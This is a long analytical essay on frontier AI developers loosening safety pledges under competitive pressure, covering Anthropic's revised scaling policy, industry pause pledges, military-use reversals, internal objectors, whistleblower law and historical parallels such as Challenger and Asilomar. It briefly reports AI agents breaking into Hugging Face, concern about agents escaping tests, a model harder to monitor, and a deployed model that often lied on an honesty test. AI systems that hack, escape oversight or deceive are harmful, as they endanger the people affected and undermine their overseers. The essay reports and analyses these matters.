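The biggest loss was Anthropic's promise to pause. The company removed language calling its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It also dropped its unilateral promise to protect future models from theft by foreign states. It still recommends that standard for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following" its industry recommendations unilaterally.

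Anthropic also raised one of its capability thresholds. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy's only threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic no longer promises a written explanation for models that reach only the old threshold.

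It did not lower any safeguard already in use, as Williams and Freund emphasise, and it added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out safety goals that Anthropic does not promise to meet, though it will publicly grade its progress. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it went ahead with them. They also cover models that only its staff can use, if these pose significantly greater risks than the public ones. Outside experts must review a report only under narrow conditions, which none of Anthropic's models met at the time.

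Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker promises about future safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until its safety is at least as good as its competitors', but only if it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that they have contained the catastrophic risk. A single careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from this promise. Anthropic also promises to delay when it has a significant lead, but that promise does not apply in a close race. So neither promise would make Anthropic delay if it were level with a careless rival, the situation in which a race is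 most dangerous.

### Why Anthropic said it changed

In the policy, Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and denied that the change was a U-turn.

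Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected its thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models appear before they finish. The American government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, Anthropic might later need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

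Karnofsky led the rewrite and had argued for it for about a year. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not neutral, but he gives the most detailed account of how the old policy worked. He thinks the policy succeeded with ASL-3. To stop people tricking a model into helping with weapons, Anthropic needed researchers to build better filters, engineers to run them cheaply, and other staff to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked. The policy gave these people a common goal despite their different managers and priorities, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved the same protection without something like it.

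Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy failed at the next level. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would need protection from foreign states within two years. He could see no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. The sense of urgency disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline never arrived.

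This is a serious argument against judging a commitment only by its strictness. A demanding but achievable requirement led Anthropic to do better safety work, while one that seemed impossible did not. But this doesn't mean Anthropic had to drop the pause. A pause is most valuable when a company cannot make its model safe in time, so being unable to build a safeguard is also a reason to keep the promise to wait for it.

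Karnofsky replies that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably do little good, because without clear evidence of danger most people would see it as a false alarm. He can imagine a future in which pausing alone would be the best way to warn people, but he doesn't want the company to commit to it in advance.

### The charge of a broken promise

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had described the old one. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, wrote in the forum's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. He thought the company was right to abandon that policy because it was unworkable, but that people who break promises should still be held accountable.

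In an earlier argument, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that anyone who thought otherwise could not have read the policy. After the policy changed, Hubinger said he had claimed only that its lines were clear, not that Anthropic wouldn't move them. Habryka replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

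Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. He said that many employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and that this "reflected pretty poor judgement". Karnofsky was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of people making important plans because of the promise.

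Mowshowitz, who collected much of this debate, credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to act on it. He concluded that the company now had only statements of intent, and that outsiders would have to decide how far to trust its leaders. Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports but worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The old thresholds, though flawed, were supposed to provide such a moment.

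Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which they thought unlikely. It could also have kept the promise and used its escape clause, but then it would have had a reason to claim that its extra risk was small even when it wasn't. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit that it would not pause alone, but said it could have promised more, such as minimum staffing or spending for the goals in its roadmap. They were also puzzled that a company blaming a collective action problem had not campaigned harder for regulation, the obvious solution. Amodei has since called for laws that would let governments block dangerous models.

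### Was the race the cause?

Dropping the pause passes the rivalry test, since both the policy and Kaplan cite competitors. Anthropic was reacting to what it expected its rivals to do if it paused, not to any particular launch. Thomas said that staff could read early discussions of a similar policy in January 2025, more than a year before the new policy came out, and that drafts close to the final version had circulated widely for at least three months.

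It also passes the evidence test, because the danger looked no smaller than before. Anthropic said that it could no longer rule out serious biological risk, and its leaders expected more dangerous models soon. It had mainly learned that safeguards were harder to build, and thresholds harder to interpret, than it had hoped. Karnofsky doesn't believe that today's systems pose a high risk of catastrophe, but he says this was not the reason for the change.

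What Anthropic would have done without rivals is harder to test, though the new policy offers some evidence. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead, so by its own account, whether it waits depends on how close its rivals are. Karnofsky similarly writes that a slowdown might be a good idea if other developers could be relied on to do the same. These are statements of intent, and Anthropic might find other reasons not to pause if it got far ahead. But they support the same conclusion as the other tests, and the most reasonable conclusion is that the race was a major cause of the decision to drop the pause.

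Much of the rest of the policy needs a different explanation. A company with no rivals would still have found its thresholds ambiguous, and might still have replaced rigid lists of safeguards with general goals. Karnofsky says that learning from such design flaws was his main motive. He also writes that he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation given in the policy. Design flaws can explain why Anthropic wanted a more flexible document, but they don't explain why the company will pause if it is ahead of its rivals and not if it is level with them.

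Financial motives for avoiding a pause are hard to separate from competitive ones. Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion, and a pause could have cost it a great deal of money even without competitors. Competition makes the same pause much more expensive because Anthropic's customers could go to OpenAI or Google, whereas a monopolist's would mostly have to wait for its next model.

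Threats from the US Department of Defense are a weak explanation for the decision, although some reports hinted at them as a cause and the timing is suggestive. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, for example, placed the decision amid these threats, which came as the department demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. But the dispute concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the policy does not cover, and Anthropic had been working on the new version for months. Two days after Anthropic published it, Amodei publicly refused the department's demand.

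### Pause pledges across the industry

The Future of Life Institute reported in its Summer 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. The index's reviewers used phrases such as "moving goalpost", and one thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board". They still gave Anthropic a B−, the highest grade of any developer's framework, because its framework was the most detailed.

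The grades should be treated with some caution. The institute relied mainly on public information and could not verify what companies told it, so a secretive company with good practices might score badly. Reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and the institute kept their individual grades confidential. The institute also listed OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in the main table but a C+ in the text.

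Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls. These are good reasons not to read much into the difference between a C and a C+. The claim about pause pledges is easier to check because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks. However, calling Anthropic's old pledge unilateral overlooks its escape clause.

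The frameworks also compare poorly with risk management in older industries. Researchers scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are understandable in such a young industry, but a company that copied the best practice already in use on every criterion would score 54%. The researchers also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

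### Keeping the words and missing the point

A developer may be able to loosen a vague commitment without rewriting it. Gallagher, whose organisation campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, gives the example of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In February 2026, it became the first OpenAI model that the company classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that, under OpenAI's framework, this should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' wishes. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard, but said that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators thought the wording was clear, but no independent body could settle the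 dispute before the model's release.

xAI's failure to keep a safety commitment was easier to see because the commitment was precise. In August 2025 the company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act on a computer than when it only answers questions.

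Neither case shows that racing was the cause. Both companies had commercial reasons to release their models, but Gallagher offers no evidence about what they would have done without competitors. A poorly drafted rule or carelessness could also explain both cases. Companies did worse at protecting model weights than at marking AI-generated content, but that may also be because security is harder.

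Legislation has not closed these gaps. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which might have prevented Anthropic from quietly ignoring its policy. But shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic could rewrite two months later. Gallagher contrasts this with financial accounting, where companies do not write the standards that their auditors apply.

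### Reversals on military use

Promises about military use were loosened in a similar way. Thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then published principles in 2018 that ruled out weapons and surveillance violating international norms. It deleted those restrictions in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had once secured a promise to keep DeepMind's technology out of military projects, co-wrote the blog post announcing the change, citing a "complex geopolitical landscape" and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. By May 2026 Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini model on classified networks.

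OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024, and by the end of that year it was working with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones. In November 2024, Meta exempted American agencies and contractors and four close allies from its ban on military use, and it later extended the exemption to other allies and NATO. Anthropic also began supplying its models to American defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024, through the data company Palantir.

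The companies mostly cite rivalry between states to explain these reversals, so the relevant race may be the one between the United States and its adversaries. Money is another obvious possible motive, since in July 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Someone who thinks democracies need better weapons to deter their enemies could also see the original bans as the mistake, and not regard the reversals as a loss of safety. The reversals show that a company can drop a clear prohibition as quickly as a vague one once it no longer wants it.

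Anthropic's refusal to support mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons is the main counterexample. Amodei reaffirmed both limits on 26 February 2026, two days after the company dropped its pause pledge, and the Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had set these limits unilaterally and kept them even when doing so harmed the company. The limits were also specific and applied to an immediate decision, whereas the pause would have applied to future models whose danger nobody could yet establish.

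On 28 February a rival, OpenAI, stepped in and announced that it would supply its own models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Critics complained that the agreement left room for mass surveillance, and OpenAI soon added language barring the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

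## Why objectors inside a developer often lose

Executives decide whether to shorten a test or rewrite a safety commitment, and some of their staff usually know enough to object. Their technical knowledge does not guarantee that they will win the argument. Some Manhattan Project scientists, for example, petitioned against bombing Japan but failed to prevent it.

### A certain cost against an uncertain harm

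Suppose a company can launch a product now or delay it for more safety work, at a cost of $1 billion. Its safety staff estimate that launching now has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and that the delay would remove this danger. The expected harm is $5 billion, five times the cost of the delay, so society would gain by waiting. But the company would go bankrupt long before paying for a disaster that large. If it would bear only $10 billion of the harm, its expected loss from launching now is $100 million, a tenth of the cost of the delay.

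The executives can therefore accept every figure from their safety staff and still have a financial reason to launch. Waiting is better for society if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%, but better for the company only if it is above 10%. An objector who appeals to the company's interests has to show that the risk is fifty times the level at which waiting becomes better for society.

The executives will also usually seem right in hindsight. If the 1% estimate is correct, 99 of every 100 such launches will go well, and each time the objector will look like an alarmist. An executive who overruled 20 of these warnings in a career would have an 82% chance of never causing a disaster.

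The cost of delay is also easier to see. A sales manager can name the customers who will go to a rival next month, while the safety staff can offer only a probability that nobody can check and that may be wrong. If the true chance of disaster were 0.1%, the expected harm would be $0.5 billion, and launching would be the right choice even for society. Some objectors ought to lose, because a company that acted on every warning would never release anything.

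### Advice without a veto

Safety staff at AI companies mostly advise. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, but the company's leaders make the decision. A board committee oversees those leaders and can delay a release. One argument for this arrangement is that people responsible only for safety gain nothing from a launch and might block harmless ones. But it also means objectors have to persuade the people responsible for revenue and schedules.

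Objectors can lose even when they have formal power. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, telling the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft and nearly all the staff backed Altman, and he returned within five days.

The four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman had evidence against him that they did not show the staff. One of the four, then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, later testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Three days after the dismissal, Sutskever signed the letter demanding Altman's return. In 2024 another of the four, Helen Toner, said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors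 had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

A law firm hired by the new board agreed that trust had broken down and that the directors had been entitled to act, but found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors did not dismiss him over worries about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is therefore a poor example of safety losing to speed and a better example of how quickly a board can lose its authority when the people it governs have money at stake and don't know why it acted.

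### The burden of proof before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, which used rubber O-rings to seal the joints between segments. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall well below freezing overnight, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints before hot gas got through. On the coldest earlier launch, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C), gas had leaked past two of them, so the engineers recommended waiting until it was at least that warm.

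NASA's managers disputed this reasoning on a conference call. They doubted the link with temperature because gas had also leaked past a seal at 75°F. Larry Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol therefore had a veto, and its managers gave it up. They asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, went through their case against launching again. Then a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers approved the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

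Boisjoly told the presidential commission on the accident that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. He said engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe. They couldn't prove that this one was unsafe in one evening, partly because their comparison focused on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The pattern became obvious when the commission added the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. The commission also noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion.

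The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers who approved the launch had followed NASA's rules and had not thought they were gambling with the crew's lives. She had expected to confirm the usual account, in which managers ignored their engineers to keep to a schedule. That account has some support. NASA had promised many more flights a year than it was achieving, and it was considering a second supplier for the boosters, which gave Thiokol a reason to please its customer.

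Vaughan's explanation starts in 1981, when hot gas damaged an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight. The design allowed for no damage. Engineers investigated and judged the risk acceptable, because tests showed that a ring could survive much more damage and each joint had a backup ring. When later flights brought worse damage, they explained that too and expanded what they considered acceptable. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgment. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance".

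Thiokol's engineers, as well as its managers, took part in the analysis that supported continued shuttle flights. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, warned in a memo that a failed booster joint could cost lives, but the following month Thiokol told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying while it worked on the problem. On the night before the Challenger launch, its engineers were arguing against years of their own company's analysis.

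Vaughan also responds to Boisjoly's complaint about the burden of proof. NASA's managers routinely challenged contractors' recommendations, and in her view they treated this recommendation not to launch like any other. Because contractors had always recommended a launch at earlier reviews, the tough questioning had made flights safer, but now it made a launch harder to stop.

Her account is more worrying than a story about a few reckless managers, because replacing them would not have solved the problem. It can still seem too kind to the managers, who chose not to ask the engineers for their votes. The account also suggests that the best time to object is when something first goes wrong in a small way, because by the time the danger is plain to the engineers, the organisation may have a long record of decisions that contradict their view.

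AI developers could make the same mistake with each new model that behaves a little worse than the last without causing a disaster. They set fixed thresholds in their safety frameworks partly to avoid this. When Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards early to Claude Opus 4, it also put the burden of proof on those who wanted fewer precautions.

### Pay, shares and silence

Employees of AI companies have little financial reason to oppose a single delay, even though they often receive much of their pay in shares. If a researcher holds $5 million of shares in a company worth $1 trillion, a delay that costs the company $1 billion reduces the value of those shares by 0.1%, or $5,000.

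Speaking out is a much bigger financial risk. If the researcher would lose half of those shares on dismissal, and a public objection carries a 10% chance of dismissal, the expected cost of objecting is $250,000. Shares may therefore affect what employees are willing to say about a delay more than what they think about it. The sums have also grown. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic was preparing in September to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

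Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. By refusing, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the policy. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

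Confidentiality weakens objectors even when they stay at the company and nobody threatens them. They can't show test results to an outside expert who might confirm their fears, and evidence the public never sees can't easily embarrass their managers. The company also has legitimate reasons for secrecy. Details of how it guards its model weights would help a thief, and stopping theft is itself a safety measure.

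### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outsiders can find it very hard to tell legitimate secrecy from the silencing of critics. On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

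OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its policies on handling information, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It did not say what they had done. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

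The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They gave a separate account of each case:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The letter says that the investigation had no precedent, that the company was developing its policies as it went along, and that he tried to follow them as they then stood.
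- Wang said that OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, but the IT department did not act. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. The letter says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work.

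All three denied leaking information to the press about a new OpenAI model that was supposedly harder to monitor. They said the leak had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

OpenAI says the researchers broke its rules on information, and the researchers say they followed the rules as they understood them. Both could be sincere if the rules were unclear, and the letter asks OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside organisations. But the researchers might have left out facts that count against them, and OpenAI might have used a minor breach to dismiss inconvenient staff. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company would have good reason to protect. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

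There is also no evidence that competition caused the dismissals, but they show one reason it is hard to slow a race from inside a company. Korbak and Balesni had to talk to outside evaluators and rivals to do their work, and a company in a race has commercial reasons to restrict those conversations.

The three researchers worried most about their colleagues still at OpenAI. They wrote that if conduct that seemed normal in September could lead to dismissal in October, everyone there would have to guess what was allowed. This could discourage objections even if the dismissals were fully justified, because the remaining employees don't know what the three did wrong either. Later that month, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

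### What whistleblower law covers

The law would probably not have protected the three researchers, whatever their motives. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, says California generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government, the police or someone at their own company, but not those who go to the press or a private group. Bullock thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection, though he says this doesn't make the dismissals right. His view is easier to accept in industries with a regulator. An employee of an aircraft manufacturer can report a fault to the FAA, but AI developers have relied on private evaluators such as METR for much of the work a regulator would do.

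Existing laws also tend to protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers come from legal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents might escape from their test and warned a government body. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee, because building a model that might escape was not a crime.

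California's Senate Bill 53 fills part of this gap. It protects employees who warn of a danger to the public, but only if the danger could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The act covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming might not be protected.

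A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would go further by protecting employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and a Democratic colleague proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, extending them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues support the proposal and want Congress to pass it before a catastrophe. Congress passed the main whistleblower laws for finance only after the collapse of Enron and the 2008 financial crisis.

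Even under a better law, employees would still have to prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. The timing is suspicious, but people who object to launches can also break workplace rules, and colleagues may never find out the real reason for a dismissal.

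### Leaving in protest

Employees who can't win an argument may decide to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, since managers listen more carefully to someone who might resign. But exit can also destroy voice, because the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to go, and those who remain complain less.

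A developer can become less cautious in this way without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 50 people in a 100-person research group want to go more slowly. Each year, a fifth of them leave, compared with a tenth of their colleagues, and only 30% of the replacements want to go more slowly. After three years, the cautious group has shrunk to about 36 people.

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 fits Hirschman's description fairly well. He and Sutskever had led the team that OpenAI had promised a share of its compute. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Eleven days after Leike's post, the company announced a new board safety committee. His departure may have contributed to this,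 but OpenAI also dissolved his team.

Hirschman's theory has to be adapted for a race because people who leave often join or start a rival. Leike went to Anthropic within weeks, and Sutskever founded a new developer, Safe Superintelligence. Exit can move talent to a more careful developer, but it can also add to the competition that made the first employer hurry.

Jacob Coxon worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, the more cautious employer, before resigning in September 2026 with a public warning that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

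Two senior colleagues publicly supported parts of this account and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies continued because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

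If Marks is right, many objectors lose to the argument that somebody worse would build the technology anyway, rather than to people who think it is safe. Their managers can accept this argument while sharing all of their fears. Better evidence of danger might then change little, because it also makes a less careful rival look more dangerous.

Hirschman offers one reason why worried people stay. A customer who gives up on a bad restaurant no longer has to eat there, but someone who resigns from an AI developer would still suffer from a catastrophe it caused. Leaving can therefore feel more irresponsible as things get worse. Hirschman saw a danger in this reasoning, because some officials who opposed the Vietnam War stayed in the American government and became its recognised doubters. Their colleagues could then feel they had heard the other side, and could predict and discount what the doubters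 would say.

Coxon's resignation attracted more attention than any earlier one. His letter received over 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and led three senators with very different views on AI to back one bill. Amodei called for a slowdown soon afterwards. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the New York City Council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing in October.

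It is hard to know how much of this he caused. The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed the industry, and Amodei may have been planning his essay anyway. Congress also passed no AI safety bills that month, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two of them. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the measures that companies and the White House did agree on as voluntary. Even so, Coxon's public departure seems to have changed the debate more than Leike's did in 2024, probably because Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he said and AI agents had already attacked real companies.

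The evidence that developers replace objectors with people who worry less about the dangers is mixed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni all took the dangers seriously, and they joined or returned to OpenAI after Leike's team had gone, though they did not stay long. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

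### Asking the government to slow everyone down

Employees can avoid some of these obstacles by asking for a rule that binds every developer. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement that eventually gathered 1,386 signatures, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask any company to stop or delay anything.

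This request is for a common limit, which would not put any one company behind its rivals. It therefore avoids the argument about competitive disadvantage that objectors often lose. Signing was also fairly safe. By the researchers' count, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, and a company can't easily dismiss that many people for signing what its chief scientist also signed.

That also makes it misleading to call the statement a revolt. Dario Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief research officer, Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Staff may have persuaded their leaders, or the statement may have asked for something the leaders already wanted.

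An executive can sign such a statement and keep racing in good conscience, because it says that nobody can be expected to slow down alone. If the government then does nothing, the employees will have won the argument inside their companies without changing what the companies do. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, seems to have seen this problem. He signed, but added that he wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

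The support of so many insiders still has some value, because a legislator who is told that a slowdown is an idea from outsiders who don't understand the technology can now point to supporters who are building it. But a signature doesn't show how much money or influence the signer would give up for a slowdown, and the statement leaves open how fast is too fast.

### How often do objectors lose?

Nobody knows what share of objections fail, because the successful ones seldom become news. If an engineer persuades a manager to fix a fault before launch, the company may prefer not to reveal how close it came to releasing something dangerous. A failed objection is more likely to end in a resignation letter, a lawsuit or an official inquiry.

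Uneven press coverage could badly distort how often objectors seem to lose. Suppose employees raise 200 serious objections in a year and win 150 of them. If the press reports one in 50 of the successes and one in five of the failures, the public will hear of 3 successes and 10 failures. Objectors will seem to lose 77% of the time when they lose 25%. Thiokol's engineers made a similar mistake when they looked mainly at flights with damaged seals.

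Confidentiality agreements hide some failed objections, and many employees never object because they expect to lose or fear for their jobs. A count of formal objections would therefore make a company with a frightened staff look harmonious.

Successes occasionally become public, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in safety tests. Such cases show that safety concerns can stop a launch, but they are no better a guide to how often that happens. Companies have an obvious reason to publicise the launches they stopped, and a cancelled product may also have had commercial problems.

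Aviation offers a way to get better evidence. Since 1976 NASA has run a system that lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report dangerous incidents in confidence, including those that did no harm. AI developers could keep a similar record of each serious objection, what the objector asked for and what the company decided, and let outside evaluators read it. The evaluators could then publish how many objections succeeded without revealing technical details. They could also compare the success rate in months when a rival had just released a new model with the rate in quieter months, which would help show whether competition makes objectors more likely to lose.

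## When developers have slowed down

Some developers slow down even when rivals are close behind. The pattern in which a developer states its ideals and later rewords a promise doesn't predict this, so these cases help show how strong the pressure to race is and what can withstand it.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped from the laboratory, and he postponed the experiment.

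In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work, to write safety rules, and they called for an international meeting. They could not enforce any of this. Berg later said that everyone observed the moratorium until the meeting, which was held at Asilomar, California, seven months after the letter.

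The request was easy to comply with because it was narrow and temporary. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and several of their leaders had signed the letter, so they were asking for limits on their own work too. A biologist who ignored the request would also have struggled to benefit, because getting credit for an experiment meant publishing it, which would have revealed the violation to the NIH and everyone else in the field.

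Very little money was at stake during the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Stanford applied for a patent on the most useful technique that November, but no company was selling anything made with it yet.

About 150 people came to Asilomar in February 1975, including lawyers, who warned the scientists that they could be sued after an accident. The attendees agreed to resume most experiments with precautions matched to the danger, and to keep deferring the riskiest ones. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on this agreement, and a laboratory that broke them could lose its federal grants. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents failed to happen, so under the evidence test for a race-driven change, the relaxation counts as learning rather than erosion.

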